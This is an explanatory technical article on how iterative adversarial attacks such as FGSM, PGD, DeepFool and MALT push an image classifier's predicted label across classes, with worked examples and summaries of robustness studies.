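# How iterative adversarial perturbations move an image's predicted label across classes

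## What is an iterative attack on an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "airplane". An adversarial attack alters the picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same object. An iterative attack does this in a series of small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, then recalculates from the new picture. After a few steps, the label of a cat picture may change to "dog", and after a few more it sometimes changes again.

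### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers at each point, for red, green and blue, and each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255 or that number rescaled to between 0 and 1. Writers on attacks often call each of these numbers a pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a much-used collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 points, or 3,072 numbers. Images from ImageNet, whose standard version has a thousand classes, commonly have about 150,000 numbers. An image can be thought of as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and any change to the image as a move from one point to another.

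The network turns this list into one raw score for each class, the logit. The class with the highest logit is the predicted label. If z(k) stands for the logit of class k, the softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities:

p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

The sum runs over all the classes. For example, if a classifier with three classes gives an image of a cat logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so logits and probabilities always give the same predicted label. But the probabilities depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling all three logits would raise the probability of "cat" to 0.98, though doubling the logits never changes any image's predicted label.

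All the images that receive the same label make up a decision region. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the top two logits are equal. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits, so the cat picture above has a margin of 2. The margin is positive when the classifier is right, zero on the boundary and negative when the label is wrong. A large margin doesn't necessarily mean that the boundary is far away in pixel space, because the distance also depends on how fast the logits change as the pixels change.

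### The loss and its gradient

An attacker needs some quantity to push on, and the usual choice is the one that most classifiers minimise in training. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out in logits:

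L(x, y) = −log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σⱼ exp z(j)

For the cat picture x the loss is about 0.13. If the probability of "cat" fell to 0.01, the loss would be 4.6.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss rises when one input number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing slopes backwards through a network's layers, can compute the gradient with respect to either the image or the weights, which are the network's adjustable internal numbers. Training keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to change them so that the loss falls. An attack uses the gradient with respect to the image to change the pixels so that the loss rises, leaving the weights fixed.

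In terms of the logits, the gradient with respect to the image (written ∇ₓ) works out as

∇ₓL(x, y) = −(1 − p(y)) ∇ₓz(y) + Σ p(i) ∇ₓz(i)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes i only. Following this gradient combines a push against the correct logit with a pull on every wrong logit, and each pull has a weight equal to that class's current probability. In the toy example "dog" gets about twenty times the weight of "frog". That does not settle which of them the image reaches, because the slopes of the two logits matter as well.

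When p(y) is extremely close to 1, every weight in the formula is close to 0, and Croce and Hein point out that the computer's limited precision can then round the whole gradient to zero. Some attacks therefore replace the cross-entropy with a loss computed directly from the logits. The best-known such loss, from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the margin with its sign reversed.

### The budget

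The budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to any pixel. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, and the label "dog" would be correct. The images within the budget form the max-norm ball, or ℓ∞ ball, which is a box centred on the original image with sides of length 2ε. Common budgets, for pixel values from 0 to 1, are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On the whole-number scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets a pixel change by at most 8 levels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted both budgets in *RobustBench*, reasoning that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball.

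Some studies instead limit the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A few pixels can then change a lot, as long as the rest hardly change.

### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

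x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, giving +1 where raising the pixel's value raises the loss and −1 where it lowers the loss. Every pixel with a non-zero slope therefore moves by the full budget ε, however steep the slope. Over a short distance, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all pixels, of slope times change in pixel value. Because the budget limits each pixel separately, moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far another can move, so the sum is largest when every pixel moves as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss. If there are n pixels and their slopes have an average size of m, the loss rises by about εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues drew attention to the factor n, because in a space of many dimensions, many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output.

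The argument is exact when the output is a linear function of the pixels. In a neural network the slopes change from place to place, and those measured at the original image may be out of date well before the edge of the ball. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore broke the move into small steps and measured the slopes again before each one, which at small budgets usually fools the classifier more often than a single step does. This is the basic iterative method:

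x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ, the iterate, is the perturbed image after t steps, and α, the step size, is the distance each pixel moves in one step. The gradient is computed at xₜ rather than at x, so a pixel that went up in one step may come down in the next. Clip enforces the budget on each pixel. If ε is 8 and a pixel starts at 100, it can move between 92 and 108, and a step that would take it to 109 leaves it at 108. Clipping also keeps every value between 0 and 255, the valid range for a pixel. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of 1 level and took either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. For a budget of 8, that makes ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach its limit.

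Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from a random point in the ball:

x₀ = x + random noise within the budget, xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces an image outside the allowed set with the nearest image inside it. For the max-norm ball, projection and clipping are the same operation. For a Euclidean budget, projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. (The "descent" in the name is a convention from optimisation. This attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

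Because of the random start, two runs of PGD on the same image begin at different points and may pass through different labels. Attackers exploit this with restarts, running PGD several times from fresh noise and counting the attack as a success if any run succeeds. An attack called "PGD" in a paper does not always have a random start. In cleverhans, an early software library of attacks, users can switch off the initial noise (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*).

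By 2004 researchers had shown that small edits could get messages past linear spam filters, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their method was a slow numerical search for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently published a gradient-based attack the same year. The fast gradient sign method reduced the computation to one gradient in 2014, and the basic iterative method recovered some of the lost precision in 2016. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, so a classifier that could withstand PGD should withstand the others.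 In 2020 Croce and Hein called PGD "the most popular method to test adversarial robustness", but thought that its fixed step size and cross-entropy loss made many classifiers look more robust than they were.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The three update rules above describe untargeted attacks. They raise the loss of the correct label, and any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong class c beforehand and steps *down* the loss for that class:

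xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, c)) )

A lower loss for class c means that the classifier gives c a higher probability. Kurakin and colleagues used a version of this rule that targets the class the classifier had rated least likely. A targeted attack that changes the label of a cat image from "cat" to "dog" has failed if the target was "frog", even though "dog" is also wrong.

All these rules require the gradient, so the attacker must know the model. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. In a transfer attack, an attacker without that knowledge computes the perturbation on a substitute model and submits the finished image to the real one, hoping to fool both. The steps follow the substitute's gradient and cross its class boundaries, which differ somewhat from the real classifier's, so the two models may label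 the image differently.

### Measuring and training resistance

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every possible perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing this is generally intractable, so in practice researchers run an attack and count the images that are still labeled correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused the classifier to mislabel some of those images. The result means little unless the attack and the budget are reported with it.

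Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests a classifier with four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest change that alters the label, and a method that uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, mainly under AutoAttack and at fixed budgets.

Adversarial training is the defence that researchers have studied most, as Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, observes. Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on a mixture of clean images and images altered by their one-step method. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its usual form, a minimum over a maximum:

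minimise over the weights: the average over training images of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget ]

The attack is the inner maximum, which PGD approximates in practice. In each round of training, PGD alters the current batch of images, and training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. The resulting classifier has different decision regions from one trained only on clean images, so an attack on it may take a different path.

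### Labels along the path

Robust accuracy measures only whether the final label is wrong. Describing the image's route across classes requires recording the predicted label at every iterate. For example, a picture of a cat might keep its label for the first three steps of an untargeted attack, be labeled "dog" for the next four and "frog" for the last three. The first wrong label is the label at the first misclassified iterate, in this case "dog". The final label is the label at the last iterate, in this case "frog". An intermediate label is any label the image takes after the original one and before the final one, so "dog" is also an intermediate label.

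If the image had kept the label "dog" to the end, its first wrong label would also have been its final label, and there would have been no intermediate label. There is also no intermediate label when a program stops an untargeted attack at the first error, as some do to save time. The list of labels can miss regions that the image passed through, because the classifier labels only the iterates and a long step can cross a thin decision region entirely.

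## How does a series of small steps change the predicted label?

The easiest classifier to analyse is a linear one, which has no layers between the pixels and the logits. Each class k has one weight for every pixel, collected in a list w(k), and one constant, the bias b(k). Its logit is the weighted sum of the pixels plus the bias:

z(k) = w(k)·x + b(k)

The dot means multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding the results. An attack on such a classifier is simple enough to work through by hand, and it gives a baseline for judging what deep networks do.

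### How the wrong classes pull on the image

In a linear classifier, the slope of a logit with respect to a pixel is simply that pixel's weight, wherever the image is. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss therefore combines −w(y) for the correct class y, with weight 1 − p(y), and w(j) for each wrong class j, with weight p(j). The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p(y) is the sum of all the p(j). Substituting that sum and collecting the terms for each wrong class gives

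∇ₓL(x, y) = Σ p(j) (w(j) − w(y))

Each term pulls the image towards one wrong class. The difference w(j) − w(y) shows which pixels should go up and which should go down for class j to gain on the correct class, and p(j) sets the strength of the pull. For two wrong classes j and k, the ratio p(j)/p(k) is exp(z(j) − z(k)), so it grows by a factor of about 2.7 each time j's logit gains one unit on k's. A wrong class that gets ahead has a stronger pull, which tends to increase its lead.

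Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rearranged the same sum by rank. If 1 is the top class, 2 the runner-up and so on, and the image still has its correct label, the gradient is

(1 − p(1)) (w(2) − w(1)) + (1 − p(1) − p(2)) (w(3) − w(2)) + …

The first term closes the gap between the runner-up and the correct class, and the second raises the third class relative to the runner-up. For the cat picture with logits of 5, 3 and 0, the coefficients are about 0.124 and 0.006, so the step is directed almost entirely at raising "dog" relative to "cat".

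These proportions depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit changes no image's label, but it raises the ratio between the probabilities of "dog" and "frog" from about 20 to about 400, so it can change the path of an attack. With a very large multiplier, almost all the pull comes from the leading wrong class, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) calls the limiting direction a "label-flip" vector. Yu and colleagues divide the logits by the gap between the top two and multiply by a constant before applying softmax, to stop rounding errors from spoiling the gradient. If the gap is large, this also gives the lower-ranked classes a bigger share of the pull. With the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the sign-reversed margin, the pull comes only from whichever wrong class has the highest logit at the time.

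The cross-entropy gradient tends to grow as the correct class loses probability, but the sign function keeps every step the same size. The growth matters more in segmentation, where a network labels each pixel separately and the attacker sums the losses. According to *TsallisPGD* (2026), pixels where the true class already has a low probability dominate the sum, and the attack has difficulty changing the labels of confidently classified pixels.

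### An example with two pixels and three classes

Take an image with two pixels, both starting at 0, and a classifier with three classes. The correct label is A.

- Class A has weights (−0.5, −0.5) and bias 4.
- Class B has weights (0.5, 0.5) and bias 3.
- Class C has weights (1.5, 1.5) and bias 0.

The difference w(B) − w(A) is (1, 1), and w(C) − w(A) is (2, 2). Both wrong classes pull both pixels upwards, so every step of an untargeted attack goes (+, +). After each pixel has moved by t, the logits are 4 − t for A, 3 + t for B and 3t for C. With a step size of 0.4 and a budget of 2, the attack runs as follows:

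| Steps taken | t | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | A |
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.14 | B |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.31 | B |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.52 | C |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.72 | C |

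The predicted label is A until t = 0.5, where the logits of A and B are equal, then B until t = 1.5, and C after that. The image ends at B with a budget of 1, and at C with a budget of 2, after passing through B. C's logit also passes A's at t = 1, but B's is already higher than both, so the label does not change.

The attack continues past B because the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of A, which keeps falling after the first error. The loss rises from about 1.5 at t = 1 to about 4.3 at t = 2. C starts with a probability of about 1%, but its logit rises three times as fast as B's. At the start, B pulls on each pixel with a strength of 0.27 and C with a strength of 0.03. C's pull exceeds B's from about t = 1.15, while the label is still B.

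### Why a label cannot return along a straight line

In the example, the image moves along a straight line and never returns to a label it has left. The same is true of any straight path under any linear classifier. If the image moves in a fixed direction d, each logit changes at a constant rate, w(k)·d, so its graph against distance is a straight line. The predicted label at any point is the class whose graph is highest there.

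Suppose the label is B at two points along the line. B's logit is then higher than A's at both points. The difference between the two logits is also a linear function of distance, so it is positive everywhere between the points as well. The same is true of B and every other class, so the label is B all the way from the first point to the second. Each label therefore occupies at most one stretch of the line, and once the image has lost a label it never regains it. Bishop, in *Linear Models for Classification*, uses this argument to prove that every decision region of a linear classifier is convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

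A class can overtake another only if its logit rises faster. The predicted labels therefore appear in order of increasing slope, which in the example is −1 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. With K classes, the label changes at most K − 1 times. Some classes are never predicted. If B had a bias of 1.5 instead of 3, its logit would be only 2.5 at t = 1, where the logits of A and C are both 3, and the label would change directly from A to C.

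PGD does not always follow a straight line, even in a linear classifier. With two classes, the gradient always points in the same direction, but with three or more, different classes can pull a pixel in opposite directions. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that in a linear classifier with several classes, usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every class. For example, a pixel's weight might be 1 higher for B than for A, and 1 lower for C than for A. PGD raises the pixel while B is more probable than C and lowers it if C becomes more probable. The path then bends, so the argument about straight lines no longer rules out a return to an earlier label.

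Despite the bends, there is a weaker guarantee that no sign step, however large, can lower the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier. This loss is a convex function of the image, so its graph never lies below the straight-line forecast made from its slopes at any point. A sign step moves every pixel in the direction that raises this forecast, or leaves the pixel where it is, so the loss cannot fall. The probability of the correct class can therefore never rise during the attack. Once it is below 1/K, the original label cannot come back, because the top class always has a probability of at least 1/K. In the example, this happens at the second step, when p(A) falls to 0.31.

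### Why many tiny changes add up

A step of 0.4 in the example reduces A's lead over B by 0.8, because both pixels contribute. In general, if class j is the only one pulling, one sign step changes the difference z(j) − z(y) by

α Σᵢ |wᵢ(j) − wᵢ(y)|

This is the step size times the sum of the absolute weight differences over all pixels. No term is negative, so no pixel's contribution cancels another's.

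A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each weight for "dog" is either 0.05 higher or 0.05 lower than the corresponding weight for "cat". If the attack changes every number by one level out of 255 in the direction that favors "dog", then "dog" gains about 0.6 on "cat". Eight such steps give about 4.8, more than enough to overturn a margin of 2. If each number instead goes up or down by one level at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the difference between the logits typically shifts by only about 0.01. The sign step is about 55 times as effective, a factor roughly equal to the square root of 3,072.

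Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% after they changed every pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the signs of the weights.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved that, for a wide range of networks before training, the effect of changing every pixel by the same small amount grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Earlier work had expected it to grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Before training, a unit with more inputs usually gets smaller weights, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so the total effect grows only with the square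 root. An ImageNet image with 150,528 pixel values has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same change to each pixel should have about 7 times the effect. In experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the square-root growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but faded as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

### What happens when pixels reach the budget

With a budget of 1 in the two-pixel example, the third step would take both pixels to 1.2, but projection brings them back to 1, a corner of the box of allowed changes. The logits there are 3, 4 and 3, so the label is B. Every later step pushes the pixels outwards and projection returns them to the same corner, so the label stays B.

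The two pixels can reach their limits at different times. If random noise starts them at 0.3 and −0.6, the first reaches its limit after two steps and the second after four. Between those steps, the image moves along the edge of the box, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes for PGD in general. This route ends at the same corner, with the same label, as the one that starts at (0, 0). A pixel at its limit moves back inwards only if its slope changes sign, which can't happen in this example.

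Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, treated the one-step attack as a linear program, the problem of maximising a weighted sum within fixed limits. Such a problem always has a solution at a corner, where every variable is at one of its limits. They interpreted PGD as solving a new linear program at each step, with the latest gradient supplying the weights. When they ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels, most of the final perturbation also consisted of pixel changes at the limit, a full 8 levels up or down. They found similar results on ImageNet.

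### What changes when the network is not linear

In a deep network, the slopes of the logits take the place of the weights, and they depend on the image's position. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) points out that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The space of images is divided into many pieces, and within each piece the network behaves like a linear classifier with its own weights and biases. The results above hold until the image crosses into another piece. At that boundary, the input to some ReLU changes sign and the slopes can jump, so the attacker needs a new gradient.

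A single ReLU is enough to bring an old label back. In the two-pixel example, we can add 5 × max(0, t − 1) to A's logit, where t is the average change of the two pixels. This has no effect up to t = 1. Above that, A's logit rises by 4 per unit of t, faster than B's or C's. Along the straight line, the label is now A until t = 0.5, B until about t = 1.33, and then A again, and it is never C.

An attacker who takes a single step of 2 using the first gradient gets logits of 7 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. The label is A, so the attack fails. With steps of 0.4, the third step moves the image past t = 1 to 1.2, where the gradient points the other way. The fourth step moves it back to 0.8, the fifth returns it to 1.2, and it keeps alternating between these two points. The label is B at both, so the attack succeeds if it stops at any step after the first.

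Steps that undo each other also move the image less far. In a linear classifier with a constant direction, 100 steps of ε/100 take every pixel to the edge of the budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard step sizes left the perturbation well short of the edge, so the effective budget was smaller than the stated one. To choose a better step size, the researchers treated successive gradients as independent random draws, an assumption they thought almost certainly false but useful for a rough estimate. Under it, T steps carry the image only about as far as √T steps in a constant direction, and one of the resulting formulas sets the step size to ε/√T. With 100 steps, each step is then a tenth of the budget instead of a hundredth.

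If the slopes hardly change before the image reaches a decision boundary, following the first gradient is enough to cross it. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, made this condition precise for a network with a single output f, whose sign gives the label. If f were linear, the Euclidean distance from an image x to the boundary would be |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient. If the gradient changes by much less than its own length over a distance of that order, a move along the first gradient will cross the boundary. They proved that this condition is very likely to hold in ReLU networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and sufficiently wide layers. The gradient can still jump at individual ReLUs, but the jumps matter less as the layers get wider. Their proof leaves open whether trained networks stay as close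 to linear.

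## Which wrong class does an image reach first?

If a classifier is linear, or nearly linear between an image and the closest decision boundary, an attacker can calculate in advance which wrong class is nearest to the image. For each wrong class, the attacker needs to know how far its logit is below the correct class's logit and how fast a change to the image can close that gap.

### The nearest class in a linear classifier

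For a wrong class j, the gap is z(y) − z(j). When the image moves a given Euclidean distance, the gap shrinks fastest if the move is in the direction of w(j) − w(y), and it then shrinks by the distance times the length of that vector. It therefore reaches zero at a distance of

d(j) = (z(y) − z(j)) / ‖w(j) − w(y)‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ stands for Euclidean length. The nearest class is the one with the smallest d(j). No other class can have overtaken the correct one at that point, because its own boundary would then be closer still.

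Under a max-norm budget, the sum of the absolute weight differences replaces the Euclidean length in the formula. The formula then gives the distance each pixel must move. In the earlier example with classes A, B and C, this distance is 0.5 for B and 1 for C, which are the values of t at which their logits passed A's.

The runner-up has the smallest logit gap by definition, but it may be farther away than a class with a much lower logit. Suppose the cat picture, with logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "frog", has only two pixels, both starting at 0. Let the weights be (0, 0) for "cat", (1, 0) for "dog" and (−2, 2) for "frog".

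| Wrong class | Probability | Gap | Sum of absolute weight differences | Distance each pixel must move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| frog | 0.006 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

"Frog" is nearer than "dog", although "dog" is 20 times as probable. "Frog" is also nearer in Euclidean distance, at about 1.77 compared with 2 for "dog".

An untargeted attack with the cross-entropy loss still moves the image towards "dog". The first pixel goes up because "dog" pulls it upwards with a strength of 0.12, while "frog" pulls it downwards with a strength of 0.012. The second pixel also goes up, because only "frog" pulls on it. The two changes cancel out in the "frog" logit, which stays at 0. The label changes to "dog" once both pixels have moved by 2, so the attack fails with a budget of 1.5. An attack aimed at "frog" would lower the first pixel and raise the second, and would succeed with a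 budget of 1.25. So even in a linear classifier, the class that PGD reaches first need not be the nearest one.

### DeepFool: applying the rule at every step

Because the slopes in a deep network change as the image moves, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied the rule afresh at each iterate. Their algorithm computes the gap and the gradient for every wrong class, treats the network as a linear classifier with those slopes, and finds the nearest class j. It then moves the image to where the boundary with j would be if the network really were linear:

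xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (z(y) − z(j)) g / ‖g‖₂², where g = ∇ₓz(j) − ∇ₓz(y)

The algorithm stops as soon as the label changes. It has no perturbation budget, and the estimated distance to the boundary determines the length of each step. The iterates can approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made the final perturbation 2% larger. They also gave a max-norm version, which divides by the sum of the absolute slopes and moves every pixel by the same amount.

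The nearest class can change from one iterate to the next, and DeepFool then moves toward the new one. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it takes the best-looking step each time without planning ahead, so it may miss the smallest possible change. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, its perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method at the smallest step size that fooled the network on 90% of images. Part of that difference arises because the sign method changes every pixel, which makes its perturbations long in Euclidean terms. The slow numerical search of Szegedy and colleagues is a more informative comparison, and on one CIFAR-10 network it averaged 2.4%, against 2.3% for DeepFool. Following the nearest class therefore seems to lead to a boundary about as close as any that researchers could then find.

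### MALT: applying the rule once

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, used the rule only at the original image, to decide which classes a longer attack should aim at. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. MALT starts with the 100 highest and gives each a score:

score(j) = (z(y) − z(j)) / ‖∇ₓz(j) − ∇ₓz(y)‖

It then targets the nine classes with the lowest scores in turn until an attack succeeds. Each attack runs 100 steps of a self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues justified the score with a proof about Euclidean distance in linear classifiers, but their experiments limited how much each pixel could change. For that limit, the formula in DeepFool would use the sum of absolute slopes.

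The score can identify a class that a ranking by confidence would miss. MALT succeeded on two ImageNet images that the full AutoAttack had failed on, by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

Such images are rare. On Swin-L, an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy was 59.90% under AutoAttack and 59.84% under MALT, a difference of three images in a test set of 5,000. The difference was one to three images on four other ImageNet classifiers, and zero to seven images out of 10,000 on four CIFAR-100 classifiers, where Melamed and colleagues took the best of five runs. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did. Robust accuracy on Swin-L stayed at 59.84% when MALT scored all the classes instead of the top 100.

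AutoAttack also runs untargeted attacks, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the ranking, but they do show that a better ranking could add little to what AutoAttack already finds. The score does improve the order of the nine targets. More of the attack's successes came from the first class it tried when it followed MALT's ranking than when it followed the order of the logits.

MALT was also about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet, because it drops AutoAttack's attacks other than targeted PGD. By the researchers' own count, MALT needs up to 1,900 passes through the network for each image, against 9,727 for AutoAttack. The choice of classes explains almost none of this difference, since nine targeted PGD attacks take 1,800 passes whichever classes they target.

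### How nearly linear are trained networks?

A score computed at the original image is useful only if the slopes stay roughly the same on the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues tested this on Swin-L and on a robust CIFAR-100 classifier. From each test image they drew a straight line to the edge of the budget, divided it into 100 equal parts and computed the gradient at each point. Their measure is the change in the gradient relative to its original length:

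α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖

Here N is the network's output and v is the displacement from the original image x. A value of 0 means the gradient is the same as at the start, and a value of 1 means the change is as long as the original gradient.

In random directions, α stayed very small all the way to the edge. Along the gradient, which is closer to what an attack does, the gradients at neighbouring points were still almost the same, but the small changes added up and α became larger. Its average was about the same on the two datasets, although ImageNet images are much larger. Melamed and colleagues took this as evidence for near-linearity. However, their formal definition, which comes from work on random networks, requires α to shrink towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, and similar averages on two datasets cannot establish that.

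Melamed and colleagues also plotted the logits on the way to several adversarial images, beside the straight lines predicted from the initial slopes. The curves mostly stayed close to the lines. They were less straight for the image that ended in the class ranked 52nd, and the researchers conjecture that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack. If so, the nearest-class rule is least reliable for the few images where the choice of class determines whether the attack succeeds.

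Near-linearity has been proved for trained networks only in a restricted case. Melamed and colleagues proved it for two-layer networks with a smooth activation function in which only the first layer is trained. The proof also requires the training images to lie in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image space, and the perturbation to be perpendicular to it.

Even small errors in the slopes can change which class looks nearest if several classes are at similar distances. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured how much distortion PGD needed to succeed on 90% of images, first with any wrong label allowed and then with each class in turn as the target. They reported squared distances, so the ratios here are the square roots of theirs. For a classifier of thirty kinds of food, with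 images of 64 by 64 pixels, a target class was on average about 1.9 times as far away as the easiest wrong class, and the hardest class was about 2.3 times as far. At 400 by 400 pixels, the ratios fell to 1.6 and 2.1. These ratios compare whole sets of images, and the spread for a single image may be wider.

### Wrong labels tend to be similar to the right one

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which labels attacked images receive. They used the 19,025 validation images that seven networks all classified correctly. Five were convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, and two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. The researchers ran PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack on one network, then gave the attacked images to the others. In 289,244 cases, another network mislabelled the attacked image.

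Of these cases, 71.1% received a label that had been among the second network's top five for the original image, and 59.6% received one from the top three. The correct class had ranked first, so the top five included only four of the 999 wrong classes.

The wrong label was also usually similar in meaning. ImageNet groups its labels in a hierarchy, and Ozbulak and colleagues counted how often the wrong label came from the same group as the right one. For a large group, this would often happen by chance, so the last column below gives the share expected if all 999 wrong classes were equally likely.

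| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Canines have the highest share, but it is only about 6.6 times what chance would give because ImageNet has so many dog breeds. The feline share is about 43 times what chance would give.

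These figures are indirect evidence about the first wrong label on an attack's path. The labels come from a second network, whose boundaries the attack did not use, and the perturbation was aimed at a chosen class on the network under attack. Ozbulak and colleagues used a PGD budget of 38/255, more than nine times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, to obtain many examples that transfer. The figures do show that a network's class ranking for the original image is a good guide to its later mistake, even when the perturbation was computed on another network.

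Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, chose target labels by their meaning. One of their sources for similarity was CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, which they used only to compare class names. For each ImageNet class, they found the most and least similar other classes, then attacked three image classifiers with each as the target. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached the most similar class on 26% to 47% of images and the least similar on 1% to 9%. A single gradient step changed the label on roughly nine images in ten, whichever class it targeted, but it reached the most similar class on only 12% to 27% of images and the least similar on at most 1%.

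With PGD, the difference disappeared, and 99% to 100% of images reached the target in both cases. Similar classes therefore seem easier to reach, as expected if they are nearer, but a strong enough attack can also reach distant ones. This makes a similar class the best guess for the first wrong label in an untargeted attack, but it is much less useful for predicting where a strong attack ends up.

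### Dominant labels

The pattern is different when one perturbation has to work on every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such a perturbation by going through a set of images. Whenever an image kept its label, they added the smallest further change that moved it across a boundary. With changes limited to 10 levels out of 255 on each pixel, a single perturbation changed GoogLeNet's label for 78.9% of ImageNet validation images.

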